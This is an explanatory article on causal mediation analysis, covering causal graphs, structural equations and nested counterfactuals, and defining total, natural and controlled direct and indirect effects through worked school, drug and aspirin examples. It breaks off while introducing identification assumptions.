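# Direct and indirect effects in causal graphs, and their use in explaining and correcting model decisions

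## Causal graphs, interventions, and factual and counterfactual scenarios

Mediation analysis is a branch of causal inference, the study of what causes what and by how much. It divides the effect of a cause X on an outcome Y into an indirect effect, which passes through an intermediate variable M called the mediator, and a direct effect, which does not. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, imagines a policymaker who can either make hiring decisions gender-blind or spend the money on equal education. The first policy targets the direct effect of gender on hiring, and the second targets the indirect effect through job qualifications. Both policies are expensive, so it helps to know beforehand which would reduce the hiring gap more.

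The study of direct and indirect effects goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in the 1920s paired equations with diagrams of arrows. For decades afterwards, social scientists mostly used linear equations, where an effect is a coefficient and the effect along a route is a product of coefficients. That approach fails when the direct and indirect routes interact. Today's definitions come from James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992 and Judea Pearl in 2001. They rely on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different.

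Machine learning researchers have since adopted causal graphs. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a system that detects depression from recorded speech. They drew its decision as a graph in which one arrow runs directly from the speaker's gender to the diagnosis, then treated the effect along that arrow as bias and subtracted it. To judge such a correction, readers need to know exactly what was subtracted and from what.

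### Graphs

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows between some of them. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y; X is then a parent of Y, and Y a child of X. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. On a directed path, all the arrows point the same way. Mediation analysis uses directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which no directed path leads from a variable back to itself.

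The discussion below uses a small example from *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016). A school assigns students by lottery to an after-hours remedial programme. X is the time a student spends in the programme, M the homework the student does, and Y the exam score. The graph has three arrows: X → M, M → Y and X → Y. Homework is the mediator, and X → Y is the direct path.

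An effect is direct only relative to the variables in the graph, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) notes. If we added a variable for how well students know the exam format, and the programme's remaining benefit came entirely through that variable, the arrow X → Y would disappear even though nothing about the school had changed.

The role of a variable in the middle of a path depends on the directions of its arrows. A mediator has one arrow coming in and one going out, as in X → M → Y. A common cause has two arrows going out. For example, hot weather raises both ice cream sales and violent crime, so the two rise and fall together although neither affects the other. In both structures, if the middle variable is the only connection between the other two, they are not associated among cases where it has the same value. If temperature were the only connection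 between ice cream sales and crime, sales would not help predict crime among days of equal temperature.

The rule reverses for a common effect, which has two arrows coming in, because selecting on it can create an association between independent causes. Suppose two fair coins are tossed independently, and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. If the bell has rung, the chance that the first coin is heads is 2/3, but it falls to 1/2 once we learn that the second is heads.

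This causes trouble in mediation because a mediator can also be a common effect. Suppose unmeasured motivation raises both homework and exam scores. Among students who did equal amounts of homework, those outside the programme needed more motivation to reach that amount, so comparing the two groups means comparing less motivated participants with more motivated outsiders. Holding homework equal, though it seems a natural way to isolate the direct path, therefore gives the wrong answer here.

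Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, explains that an arrow in a causal graph marks only a possible influence, whose strength remains to be found and may be zero. A missing arrow is the stronger claim that there is no direct influence at all. Leaving out the arrow from M to X in the school's graph, for instance, means claiming that homework does not affect time in the programme, which is easy to believe because of the lottery. Observational data cannot test one such claim in isolation, but several claims together can have testable consequences. For example, if Z → X → Y is the complete graph, with no hidden common causes, Z and Y must be unassociated among cases with the same X.

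### Structural equations

A graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how. Structural equations supply the rest:

X = f(U_X)

M = f(X, U_M)

Y = f(X, M, U_Y)

The letter f stands for a different function in each line. The equals sign works like assignment in a programming language, where the right side determines the left side and not the reverse. Equations in ordinary algebra have no such direction. If a symptom y depends on a disease x through y = βx + u, the equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which reads as though the symptom produced the disease. Wright added arrows to his equations to rule out that reading.

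The U terms are background factors, meaning everything that affects a variable and does not appear elsewhere in the model. U_M covers whatever makes one student do more homework than another with equal time in the programme, such as a quiet room at home or a strict parent. These factors are real even when nobody can measure them. Together, U_X, U_M and U_Y describe one individual completely within the model, because their values determine X, M and Y through the equations.

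Confounding also enters through the background factors. Two variables are confounded when something other than the effect under study makes them move together, most often a common cause. If intelligence affects both time spent on homework and exam scores, it belongs to both U_M and U_Y. The two are then correlated, and the association between homework and scores overstates or understates the effect of homework. Graphs usually show this correlation as a dashed, double-headed arrow. Leaving out the arrow amounts to claiming that the background factors are independent.

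### Setting a variable and observing it

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob determines the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. With the knob on high and the igniter pressed, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If someone then forces the flame to low by other means, "flame = low" replaces the equation for the flame, and solving the system again gives rare meat. The gas level stays high because changes travel only forward along the arrows. In the graph, the intervention erases every arrow that points into the flame.

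Pearl writes an intervention that sets X to x as do(X = x). The probability of Y given X = x describes the cases in which X happened to be x, whereas the probability of Y given do(X = x) describes what would happen if someone set X to x for everyone. For example, low ice cream sales and low crime go together in a town's records, but closing every ice cream shop there would not change the crime rate.

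The two can even point in opposite directions. In their chapter *The Effects of Interventions*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give invented figures for 700 patients who chose for themselves whether to take a drug. Among men, 93 percent of those who took it recovered, against 87 percent of those who did not. Among women, the figures were 73 and 69 percent. The drug helps both groups. Yet in the pooled data, about 78 percent of takers recovered, against 83 percent of non-takers, because women recovered less often with or without the drug and made up 263 of the 350 takers. Gender is a common cause of taking the drug and of recovery.

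To find what would happen if everybody took the drug, we weight the recovery rates for men and women by their numbers in the whole population, 357 men and 343 women. This gives a recovery rate of 83.2 percent with the drug and 78.2 percent without it. The drug therefore raises recovery by five points, whereas the raw comparison showed a loss of about five. Whether this correction is appropriate depends on the graph. If the third variable had been blood pressure measured after treatment, a mediator, the same weighting would have been a mistake because it would remove the part of the drug's effect that passes through blood pressure.

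### A counterfactual for one student

Interventions describe what would happen to a population. A counterfactual can concern one individual about whom something is already known, and that knowledge changes the answer. *Causal Inference in Statistics* follows a student named Joe. Each variable counts standard deviations above or below the average student, and the equations are

M = 0.5X + U_M

Y = 0.7X + 0.4M + U_Y

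Joe has X = 0.5, M = 1 and Y = 1.5. What would he have scored with twice the homework?

1. Infer the background factors from what happened. U_M = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and U_Y = 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75.
2. Change the equation. The line for M becomes M = 2.
3. Recompute, with Joe's own background factors. Y = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.9.

Textbooks call the steps abduction, action and prediction. Abduction distinguishes a counterfactual from an ordinary intervention. If the school made every student do homework at level 2, the average score would be 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, since X and U_Y average zero. Joe would get 1.9 because the calculation uses his own values of X and U_Y. He scored higher than his attendance and homework account for, and the calculation assumes that whatever explains this would not change.

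### Giving X two values at once

The question about Joe set homework, the mediator, to a chosen number. In mediation analysis, we want to find how much of the programme's effect runs through homework, so we switch off that route and leave the direct one working. To do this, we instead set homework to the amount Joe would have done after spending only an average amount of time in the programme, and ask what he would have scored with that homework and the time he actually spent there.

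If Joe had spent the average time in the programme (X = 0), his background factors from step 1 imply that his homework would have been M = 0.5 × 0 + 0.75 = 0.75 instead of 1. Using this value in the equation for his score, while keeping X at its actual value, gives Y = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.40. His actual score was 1.50, so the extra homework he did because of the programme raised his score by 0.1 standard deviations.

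In general notation, x is the actual value of the cause and x* the value for comparison. M_x* is the value the mediator would take if X were x*. The quantity just computed is then

Y(x, M_x*)

which stands for the outcome when X is x and, at the same time, M has the value it would have had under x*. It is called a nested counterfactual, because one counterfactual, M_x*, sits inside another. Notation varies; *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), for instance, has Y(a, M(a′)). When the two values coincide the nesting makes no difference, and Y(x, M_x) is simply the outcome under x.

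M_x* varies between students. Without the programme, a student with a quiet room at home would have done a fair amount of homework, and another student almost none. Setting homework to M_x* keeps each student at their own value. Fixing it at two hours for the whole school is a different operation, used to answer a different question.

Hu and colleagues call Y(x, M_x) the factual scenario, since it is the case that occurred, and Y(x, M_x*) the counterfactual scenario. They point out that X can have two values at once only in the counterfactual scenario. Researchers cannot observe this scenario, because a student who took part in the programme did homework as a participant, and there is no record of what the same student would have done otherwise. Randomizing both the programme and the homework does not help, since, as Pearl puts it, there is "no way to rerun history". According to him, this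 was enough to make researchers abandon such quantities for nine years after 1992.

Holding the mediator M constant blocks the route through M, which isolates a direct effect. The indirect effect can't be isolated in the same way, because there is no variable to hold constant that would block the arrow X → Y and leave the route through M open. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) instead defines the effect along chosen paths without holding anything constant on the others. It does this with a nested counterfactual, in which the outcome equation receives one value of X and the mediator equation receives another.

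Joe's equations are linear, which hides something. Take instead a model with no background factors at all:

M = X

Y = X + M + 2XM

Let x = 1 and x* = 0, so that M_1 = 1 and M_0 = 0. Two settings for the outcome and two for the mediator give four cases.

| Quantity | X in the outcome equation | M | Calculation | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(1, M_1) | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 2 | 4 |
| Y(1, M_0) | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1 |
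| Y(0, M_1) | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 + 0 | 1 |
| Y(0, M_0) | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

Only the first and last rows can occur without an intervention, because M always equals X. The middle two are the nested ones. Moving the mediator from 0 to 1 raises Y by 3 when X is 1 (from 1 to 4), but only by 1 when X is 0 (from 0 to 1), because the term 2XM is zero unless X and M are both nonzero. Either 3 or 1 is therefore a defensible answer to how much the mediator contributes. For Joe, the corresponding change in homework adds 0.1 to the outcome whichever value of X the outcome equation receives. The total, direct and indirect effects are all differences between pairs of the four values of Y.

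### Reference values and averages

Each of these differences is defined relative to a reference value x*, so a different reference gives a different effect. In the same model with x = 2, Y(2, M_2) = 2 + 2 + 8 = 12. Against a reference of 0, the whole change is 12, and resetting the mediator to M_0 lowers Y from 12 to 2, a loss of 10. Against a reference of 1, the whole change is 12 − 4 = 8, and resetting the mediator to M_1 lowers Y from 12 to 7, a loss of 5. Resetting the mediator therefore removes five sixths of the change in the first case and five eighths in the second, even though the equations and the actual value of X are the same.

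In medicine the reference is often easy to choose, because some patients actually receive no treatment. The choice was less straightforward in Joe's case, where zero meant average attendance, not absence. For gender, a lawyer would compare a woman with a man. Hu and colleagues instead use a reference state with no gender information and no sound, which no speaker has ever been in.

The formulas above give the effect for one person with particular background factors. The population effect is the average of these individual effects. Suppose the mediator responds to X in only half the population, so that M = X for that half and M = 0 for the rest, with Y as before. For those who respond, Y(1, M_1) − Y(1, M_0) is 4 − 1 = 3. For the others it is 1 − 1 = 0. The average is 1.5, although no individual has an effect of that size. This average can help a policymaker choose between two programmes, but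 explaining a decision about a particular person requires that person's own background factors, as with Joe.

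## Total, direct and indirect effects, and how their interaction is counted

The total, direct and indirect effects are differences between the four outcomes Y(x, M_x), Y(x, M_x*), Y(x*, M_x) and Y(x*, M_x*). Researchers have called two of these differences the "indirect effect". The two agree in linear models but can differ greatly in others.

### Linear path analysis

In the linear models that social scientists took over from Wright, every arrow has one coefficient. For the school's remedial programme, the equations are

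M = αX + U_M

Y = βX + γM + U_Y

An extra unit of time in the programme directly adds β to the exam score. It also adds α units of homework, each of which raises the score by γ, so the indirect effect through homework is αγ. The total effect is β + αγ. In Joe's equations, α is 0.5, β is 0.7 and γ is 0.4, so the direct effect per unit of X is 0.7, the indirect effect is 0.2 and the total effect is 0.9.

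In 1986 the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published the best-known method of estimating these quantities. As Pearl describes it, the researcher first regresses Y on X alone, which gives the total effect, and then adds M to the regression. With Joe's equations, the coefficient on X would fall from 0.9 to 0.7, and the drop of 0.2 is the indirect effect. The researcher can instead estimate α and γ separately and multiply them. The two methods always give the same number, which is correct if the background factors are independent.

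Both methods also need what Pearl calls effect constancy, which means that the effect of one variable on another must be the same at every level of a third. The small model from the previous section, with M = X and Y = X + M + 2XM, violates this. Multiplication therefore gives an indirect effect of 1 when X is held at 0 and 3 when X is held at 1. Subtraction also gives two answers. The total effect is 4, and the direct effect of X is 1 when M is held at 0 and 3 when M is held at 1, which leaves an indirect effect of 3 or 1. In Pearl's judgement, attempts to extend the two methods to nonlinear systems have produced distorted results that nobody can reconcile.

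Subtraction and multiplication still give the same indirect effect in some nonlinear cases. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* constructs a population without confounding and, among other restrictions, excludes anyone in whom the exposure and the mediator cause the outcome only in combination. The total effect is 0.5646 and the direct effect is 0.3793. Subtraction gives an indirect effect of 0.1853, as does multiplication (0.6036 × 0.3070). Without such restrictions, the direct effect need not be part of the total effect.

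### The definitions

The modern approach defines each effect as a difference between outcomes, so the definitions apply to any equations. In a linear model, they give the familiar coefficients. In each case, X changes from the reference value x* to the actual value x.

The **total effect** (TE) is the change in Y when X changes and the mediator M responds as it normally would. The **controlled direct effect** (CDE) is the change in Y when X changes while M is held at the same level m for everybody, so each m has its own CDE. The **natural direct effect** (NDE) is the change in Y when X changes while each individual's M stays at the value it would have under x*.

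The **natural indirect effect** (NIE) is the change in the outcome when the mediator moves from M_x* to M_x while X is held at x* in the outcome equation. The **total indirect effect** (TIE) is the change from the same movement of the mediator, but with X held at x.

| Effect | Formula | Joe, X from 0 to 0.5 | Y = X + M + 2XM, X from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TE | Y(x, M_x) − Y(x*, M_x*) | 0.45 | 4 |
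| CDE(m) | Y(x, m) − Y(x*, m) | 0.35 at any m | 1 at m = 0, 3 at m = 1 |
| NDE | Y(x, M_x*) − Y(x*, M_x*) | 0.35 | 1 |
| NIE | Y(x*, M_x) − Y(x*, M_x*) | 0.10 | 1 |
| TIE | Y(x, M_x) − Y(x, M_x*) | 0.10 | 3 |

Subtracting the NDE from the TE always gives the TIE, because Y(x*, M_x*) appears in both and cancels. For Joe the NIE equals the TIE, so adding either one to the NDE gives the TE. In the other model the NDE and the NIE add up to only 2, out of a total effect of 4. The missing 2 is the interaction, which comes from the term 2XM and is included in the TIE but not in the NIE.

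### Controlled and natural direct effects

For both the controlled direct effect (CDE) and the natural direct effect (NDE), the mediator is held fixed while the treatment X changes. The researcher chooses the mediator's level for the CDE, while for the NDE each person keeps the level they would have had without treatment.

In an example from Pearl's 2001 paper, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. One patient takes aspirin only if treated, and the drug helps this patient only when taken with aspirin. If aspirin also does nothing by itself, the equations are M = X and Y = XM, where X is treatment, M is aspirin and Y is recovery.

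Treatment cures this patient, so the total effect is 1. If a doctor ensures that the patient takes aspirin with or without treatment, treatment still determines whether the patient recovers, so the CDE is 1. If the doctor withholds aspirin in both cases, the CDE is 0. The NDE is also 0, because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated, and treatment fails without it. The natural indirect effect is 0 as well, because the patient would stay ill if given aspirin without treatment, but the TIE is 1.

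Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive and the natural effect descriptive. To decide whether patients should take aspirin during treatment, a doctor needs the CDE with aspirin and the CDE without it. The manufacturer may instead want to know whether the drug would still work if a new version caused no headaches. The average NDE answers this, because patients on the new version would take as much aspirin as they do when untreated. That amount varies from person to person, and some people take aspirin even when untreated because they get headaches for other reasons. For the patient in the example, the new version would be useless.

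A trial that assigns both the drug and the aspirin dose can measure a CDE directly, but estimating the NDE requires further assumptions because its definition contains a nested counterfactual.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) gives a second example, which involves a whole population. Researchers run a hypothetical trial of ivermectin, a drug against river blindness that local shops also sell. The drug can set off an immune reaction that damages some patients' sight, so people in the trial have access to a clinic that treats the reaction. People outside the trial do not. Being in the trial (X) affects eyesight (Y) through the clinic and also by changing who takes ivermectin (M). The clinic has one CDE if nobody takes ivermectin and another if everybody does. The NDE is the benefit of the clinic if people take ivermectin as they would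 have chosen to outside the trial. A health ministry that planned to open a clinic and leave the shops alone would want to know the NDE, provided that the clinic did not change who bought the drug.

### Why holding variables fixed cannot isolate an indirect effect

Holding a variable fixed cannot block the arrow X → Y while leaving the route through M open, and subtracting a CDE from the total effect does not reliably isolate that route. Consider a second patient, who takes aspirin every day for an unrelated reason. As before, the drug works only with aspirin. Treatment cures this patient, so the TE is 1, and the CDE without aspirin is 0. The difference is 1, even though the drug did not change how much aspirin the patient took and so had no effect through the mediator. TE minus CDE gives the part of the effect that would disappear if nobody could take aspirin. That may be worth knowing,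 but it includes cases in which the mediator was present but unchanged by the treatment. TE minus NDE avoids this error. The NDE keeps this patient's aspirin at its usual level, so it is 1 and the remainder is 0.

In 2000 Pearl still wrote that the concept of an indirect effect had no operational meaning, but his 2001 paper gave it one by using nested counterfactuals. The natural indirect effect of the drug is the change in outcome when we withhold the drug but give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

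People sometimes do interfere with one route only. Pearl's example is a firm whose decisions affect its profits both directly and through a competitor's reaction. If the firm carries out a decision but conceals it from the competitor, the effect on profits is the natural direct effect. If the firm makes the competitor believe it has taken the decision but secretly tells its own agents to ignore the decision, the effect on profits is the natural indirect effect. A more detailed model could represent the agents as a variable and fix that variable, but the natural effects let us answer the question with the simpler model.

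### Pure and total effects

The ideas behind these definitions are older than Pearl's paper. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) warned that the usual way to estimate a direct effect at the time, adjusting for the intermediate variable, can give a biased answer. They also showed that a randomized crossover trial, in which each participant receives both the treatment and the control at different times, does not separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Such a trial can show the value of a person's mediator under each condition, but it cannot show Y(x, M_x*).

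Robins and Greenland called the effects "pure" and "total". Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, explain the pure direct effect as the effect the treatment would have had if something had blocked its influence on the intermediate variable. They imagine a trial in which X is smoking, M is high blood pressure a month later and Y is a heart attack within three months. The pure direct effect is the extra risk of a heart attack from smoking if each person's blood pressure stayed as it would have been had they quit. Pearl's NDE is the same quantity.

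In this vocabulary there are two direct and two indirect effects, and Robins and colleagues set out the two ways of combining them:

TE = pure direct effect + total indirect effect

TE = total direct effect + pure indirect effect

The pure indirect effect is Pearl's NIE. The total direct effect, which has no separate name in Pearl's scheme, is Y(x, M_x) − Y(x*, M_x), the change in Y when X changes from x* to x while the mediator is held at the value it would take under x. In the model with Y = X + M + 2XM, the total effect of 4 splits into a pure direct effect of 1 and a total indirect effect of 3, or into a total direct effect of 3 and a pure indirect effect of 1. In each split, the component called "total" includes the interaction.

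Natural effects were then neglected for nine years, until Pearl's 2001 paper gave conditions for estimating them from data and described policies for which they were the right quantity. Researchers adopted them widely but never settled on names. In their teaching slides, *Statistical Learning in Mediation Analysis*, Benkeser, Díaz and Carone (2021) use "natural indirect effect" for Y(x, M_x) − Y(x, M_x*), which is the TIE. Their example compares the flu risk of vaccinated people with the risk they would have if they were vaccinated but had only the antibodies of the unvaccinated. They then give the other split as an alternative and advise researchers to state which version they report. Readers therefore have to check whether the formula for a "natural indirect effect" holds X at x or at x*.

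### The programme and the homework

In his 2014 article, Pearl works through invented figures for an imagined randomized trial of a school programme. X = 1 means that a student took part, M = 1 that the student spent more than three hours a week on homework, and Y = 1 that the student passed the exam. Pearl assumes that nothing confounds the relationship between homework and exam success.

| | Pass rate with homework | Pass rate without homework | Share who do the homework |
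|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| No programme | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Suppose someone argues that the programme works only because it gets students to do their homework, and that the school could get the same result more cheaply by, say, counting homework towards the final grade. The teachers reply that the curriculum itself makes the difference. To judge between them, we first compute the average pass rate for each of the four combinations, weighting the pass rates with and without homework by the share of students who do it.

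| Quantity | Calculation | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Y(1, M_1) | 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Y(1, M_0) | 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Y(0, M_1) | 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 | 0.275 |
| Y(0, M_0) | 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 | 0.24 |

(Anyone who checks this against Pearl's article will find 0.10 printed there in place of the last 0.60. It is a misprint, and his result is correct.)

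The effects follow by subtraction:

TE = 0.70 − 0.24 = 0.46

NDE = 0.56 − 0.24 = 0.32

NIE = 0.275 − 0.24 = 0.035

TIE = 0.70 − 0.56 = 0.14

Interaction = TE − NDE − NIE = 0.46 − 0.32 − 0.035 = 0.105

The NDE is also a weighted average of two controlled direct effects, with weights given by the shares of students who do and don't do the homework without the programme. The programme raises the pass rate by 0.50 (from 0.30 to 0.80) among students who do the homework and by 0.20 (from 0.20 to 0.40) among those who don't. Without the programme, 40 percent of students do the homework, so the NDE is 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.32.

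The two indirect effects differ because homework raises the pass rate by 40 percentage points inside the programme but only 10 outside it. In both effects, the programme raises the share of students who do the homework by 35 percentage points. The TIE is therefore 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14, and the NIE is 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.035. The interaction is the increase in homework multiplied by its extra benefit inside the programme, or 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105.

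On these figures, if the school chose the cheap alternative of dropping the programme and getting students to do as much homework as participants do, the pass rate would rise by only 3.5 points, compared with 46 for the programme. The teachers are mostly right, since the programme would still add 32 points if it had no influence on homework. But they would be wrong to call homework a side issue, because the other 14 points depend on it.

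### What is owed to mediation and what mediation explains

Pearl distinguishes the part of the total effect "owed to" mediation from the part "explained by" it. The part owed to mediation is TE minus NDE, called TIE here, and would be lost if the mediator stopped responding to X. The part explained by mediation is the NIE, which the mediator would produce even if X had no other influence on the outcome. He calls the first the necessary component of mediation and the second the sufficient component. In the school example, 0.14/0.46, or about 30 percent, of the programme's effect is owed to the increase in homework, and 0.035/0.46, or just under 8 percent, is explained by it.

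The patient who takes aspirin only when treated is the extreme case, because the cure depends entirely on the aspirin but the aspirin alone produces none of it. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a similar example from Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie. A drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them, and neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone. The natural direct and indirect effects are therefore both zero, although the drug works.

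Similarly, the direct path in the school example produces an effect of 0.32 on its own, while the part owed to it is what would be lost if only the homework changed, 0.46 − 0.035 = 0.425. The parts owed to the two paths add up to 0.14 + 0.425 = 0.565, which is more than the total effect because the interaction needs both paths and so is counted twice. The effects each path achieves alone add up to only 0.355, because they leave the interaction out. So a statement such as "30 percent of the effect is due to homework" does not imply that the other 70 percent would have happened without the programme's direct contribution.

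So far the interaction has been positive, which makes the TIE larger than the NIE, but it can also be negative. Suppose a smoke detector (X) sounds a horn in the hall and also triggers an alarm by the bed (M), and either noise is enough to wake the sleeper (Y). The total effect is 1. If we disconnect the bedside alarm, the horn still wakes the sleeper, so the NDE is 1. If we silence the horn, the bedside alarm still wakes the sleeper, so the NIE is also 1. The TIE is 0 because the bedside alarm makes no difference when the horn is sounding. The interaction is therefore −1. Someone who reported only the TIE would conclude that the bedside alarm contributes nothing, although it can wake the sleeper by itself.

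### Is TE minus NDE "the" indirect effect?

Pearl objects to authors who define the natural indirect effect as TE minus NDE. The definition guarantees that the two parts add up to the total, but in his view it adds no new information, and it measures a change in the wrong direction. His argument rests on a theorem from his 2001 paper:

TE(x* → x) = NDE(x* → x) − NIE(x → x*)

The last term is the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from x back to x*. In the school example, we would start with participants, keep them in the programme and cut their homework to what non-participants do. The pass rate would fall from 0.70 to 0.56, a change of −0.14, so the total effect is 0.32 − (−0.14) = 0.46. The TIE is therefore the NIE of leaving the programme, with its sign changed. In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effects, so the TIE equals the NIE and TE = NDE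 + NIE. In other models, Pearl argues, comparing the TIE with the NDE means comparing a mediated effect under one direction of change with an unmediated effect under the other.

The TIE can, however, be read as a forward change. Suppose the school introduces the programme in two stages. Students first join while their homework stays as it was, and the pass rate rises from 0.24 to 0.56. Then homework increases, and the pass rate rises to 0.70. The first rise is the NDE and the second is the TIE. If homework increases first and the programme comes second, the pass rate rises from 0.24 to 0.275 and then to 0.70, and these rises are the NIE and the total direct effect. In either order, the interaction is counted in the effect of whichever change comes second. The equations don't favour one order, so Pearl's objection holds against calling the TIE *the* indirect effect. It does not make the TIE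 meaningless, and Pearl himself uses the same difference to measure the part of the effect owed to mediation.

One reason to prefer the TIE for some purposes is that the interaction in the school example exists only because the programme increases homework, so it is reasonable to count it as mediated. Applied researchers often do. For example, *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, which uses aerobic exercise and Parkinson's disease as its case study, includes the interaction in the percentage mediated. But the interaction depends just as much on the direct path, since there would be no interaction if the programme raised the pass rate by the same amount with and without homework.

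There is a better reason to use the TIE when explaining a decision that has already been made. The TIE compares the factual scenario, Y(x, M_x), with what would have happened if the mediator had not responded to X. Both terms of the NIE set X to its reference value in the outcome equation, so neither describes the case being explained. Joe was in the programme and wanted to know how the extra homework affected his own score, so the TIE is the relevant effect for him. A school considering a homework scheme instead of the programme needs the NIE, because its students would not be in the programme.

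The choice also affects what remains after a correction. Hu and colleagues subtract the NDE from the TE to remove the influence of gender from a diagnosis. This subtraction keeps the entire interaction, which would not exist without the direct path.

### Counting the interaction separately

We can avoid assigning the interaction to either side by reporting three numbers. For the school these are 0.32 for the NDE, 0.035 for the NIE and 0.105 for the interaction. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele went a step further and divided the total effect into four parts. In the form given by *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, and with m for a fixed level of the mediator that the researcher chooses, the parts are

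CDE(m) = Y(x, m) − Y(x*, m)

Reference interaction = Y(x, M_x*) − Y(x*, M_x*) − Y(x, m) + Y(x*, m)

Mediated interaction = Y(x, M_x) − Y(x*, M_x) − Y(x, M_x*) + Y(x*, M_x*)

NIE = Y(x*, M_x) − Y(x*, M_x*)

The first two add up to the NDE, and the last two add up to the TIE. The mediated interaction is what we have called "the interaction" up to now. The reference interaction is new, and covers cases in which X works better or worse because of a mediator that would have been there even without X.

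The two aspirin patients show the difference when the level m is no aspirin. Both recover only if they take the drug and aspirin together. For the patient who takes aspirin only when treated, the whole effect is mediated interaction, because the drug also causes the patient to take aspirin. For the patient who takes aspirin every day, the whole effect is reference interaction. This part belongs to the direct effect because the drug did not cause the aspirin use.

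In the school, the results depend partly on the chosen level of homework:

| Component | Needs mediation? | Needs interaction? | Value with m = no homework | Value with m = homework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDE(m) | No | No | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Reference interaction | No | Yes | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Mediated interaction | Yes | Yes | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| NIE | Yes | No | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Total effect | | | 0.46 | 0.46 |

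With no homework as the fixed level, the programme adds 0.20 for every student. It adds a further 0.30 for students who do homework, and 40 percent would do it in any case, so this contributes 0.12 on average. With homework as the fixed level, the CDE is 0.50, which overstates the programme's effect on the 60 percent who would not do homework, and the reference interaction is negative to correct for this. The last two components don't change, because m cancels out of them.

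With no homework as the fixed level, mediation accounts for (0.035 + 0.105)/0.46, about 30 percent of the effect, and interaction for (0.12 + 0.105)/0.46, about 49 percent. The two percentages overlap because both include the mediated interaction. The main advantage of reporting the four parts is that readers who disagree about where the interaction belongs can add them up as they see fit. They can also see when the interaction is large, whereas a single "percentage mediated" of 30 would look the same if the mediated effect involved no interaction. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, note that statistical analyses often treat mediated interaction as a nuisance, and use three hypothetical clinical cases to argue that it can be informative in its own right.

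The size of the interaction also depends on the scale of the outcome. All the effects above are differences, as is usual, though Pearl notes that researchers could use ratios instead. For example, a classifier might add two inputs to get a score, s = X + M, where M = X, and then convert the score into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−s). When X goes from 0 to 1, the score goes from 0 to 2. The NDE and the NIE are both 1, and there is no interaction. The probability goes from 0.500 to 0.881, a total effect of 0.381. Changing either input alone raises it to 0.731, so the NDE and the NIE are both 0.231, and the interaction is 0.381 − 0.462 = −0.081. The TIE is 0.150. The mediator therefore accounts for half of the effect on the score by either the TIE or the NIE, but for 39 percent of the effect on the probability by the TIE and 61 percent by the NIE.

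## When direct and indirect effects can be computed from data or from a running model

In the school example, the natural direct effect (NDE) depends on Y(1, M_0), the pass rate of students who attend the programme but do only the homework they would have done without it. No student was ever in that position, so we calculated 0.56 by combining the pass rates of participants with the homework rates of non-participants. Statisticians have argued for more than twenty years about the assumption behind that step.

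### Why randomizing both variables is not enough

Suppose the school runs two experiments. In the first, it allocates places in the programme by lottery and records who does homework, which shows how common homework is with and without the programme. In the second, it allocates both the programme and the homework by lottery, which gives the average of Y(x, m) for all four combinations, and so every controlled direct effect (CDE). But neither experiment shows how the students who would do homework without the programme would perform in it. Pearl explains that this would require testing the same students twice.

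The missing information can change the answer a great deal. In the programme, 80 percent of students pass with homework and 40 percent pass without it. If homework never makes anyone fail, then 40 percent of students in the programme pass with or without homework, 40 percent pass only if they do it, and 20 percent fail either way. Without the programme, 40 percent of students do homework, but we don't know how many of them come from each of these three groups.

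- If they are exactly the students who need homework to pass, Y(1, M_0) is 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, and the NDE is 0.80 − 0.24 = 0.56.
- If none of them need it, Y(1, M_0) is 0.40, and the NDE is 0.16.
- If they are a cross-section of the school, 40 percent of those who need homework do it. Y(1, M_0) is then 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.56, and the NDE is 0.32.

Both experiments would give the same results in all three cases. The total indirect effect (TIE), which is 0.46 minus the NDE, could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.30. Robins and colleagues give a formula for the widest possible range of the NDE, which also allows for students whom homework harms. For the school, that range is −0.04 to 0.56.

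### The conditions

To get a single number, researchers have to assume something like the third case. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) sets out the usual assumptions. Here, C stands for measured characteristics that X does not affect, ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "among cases with the same".

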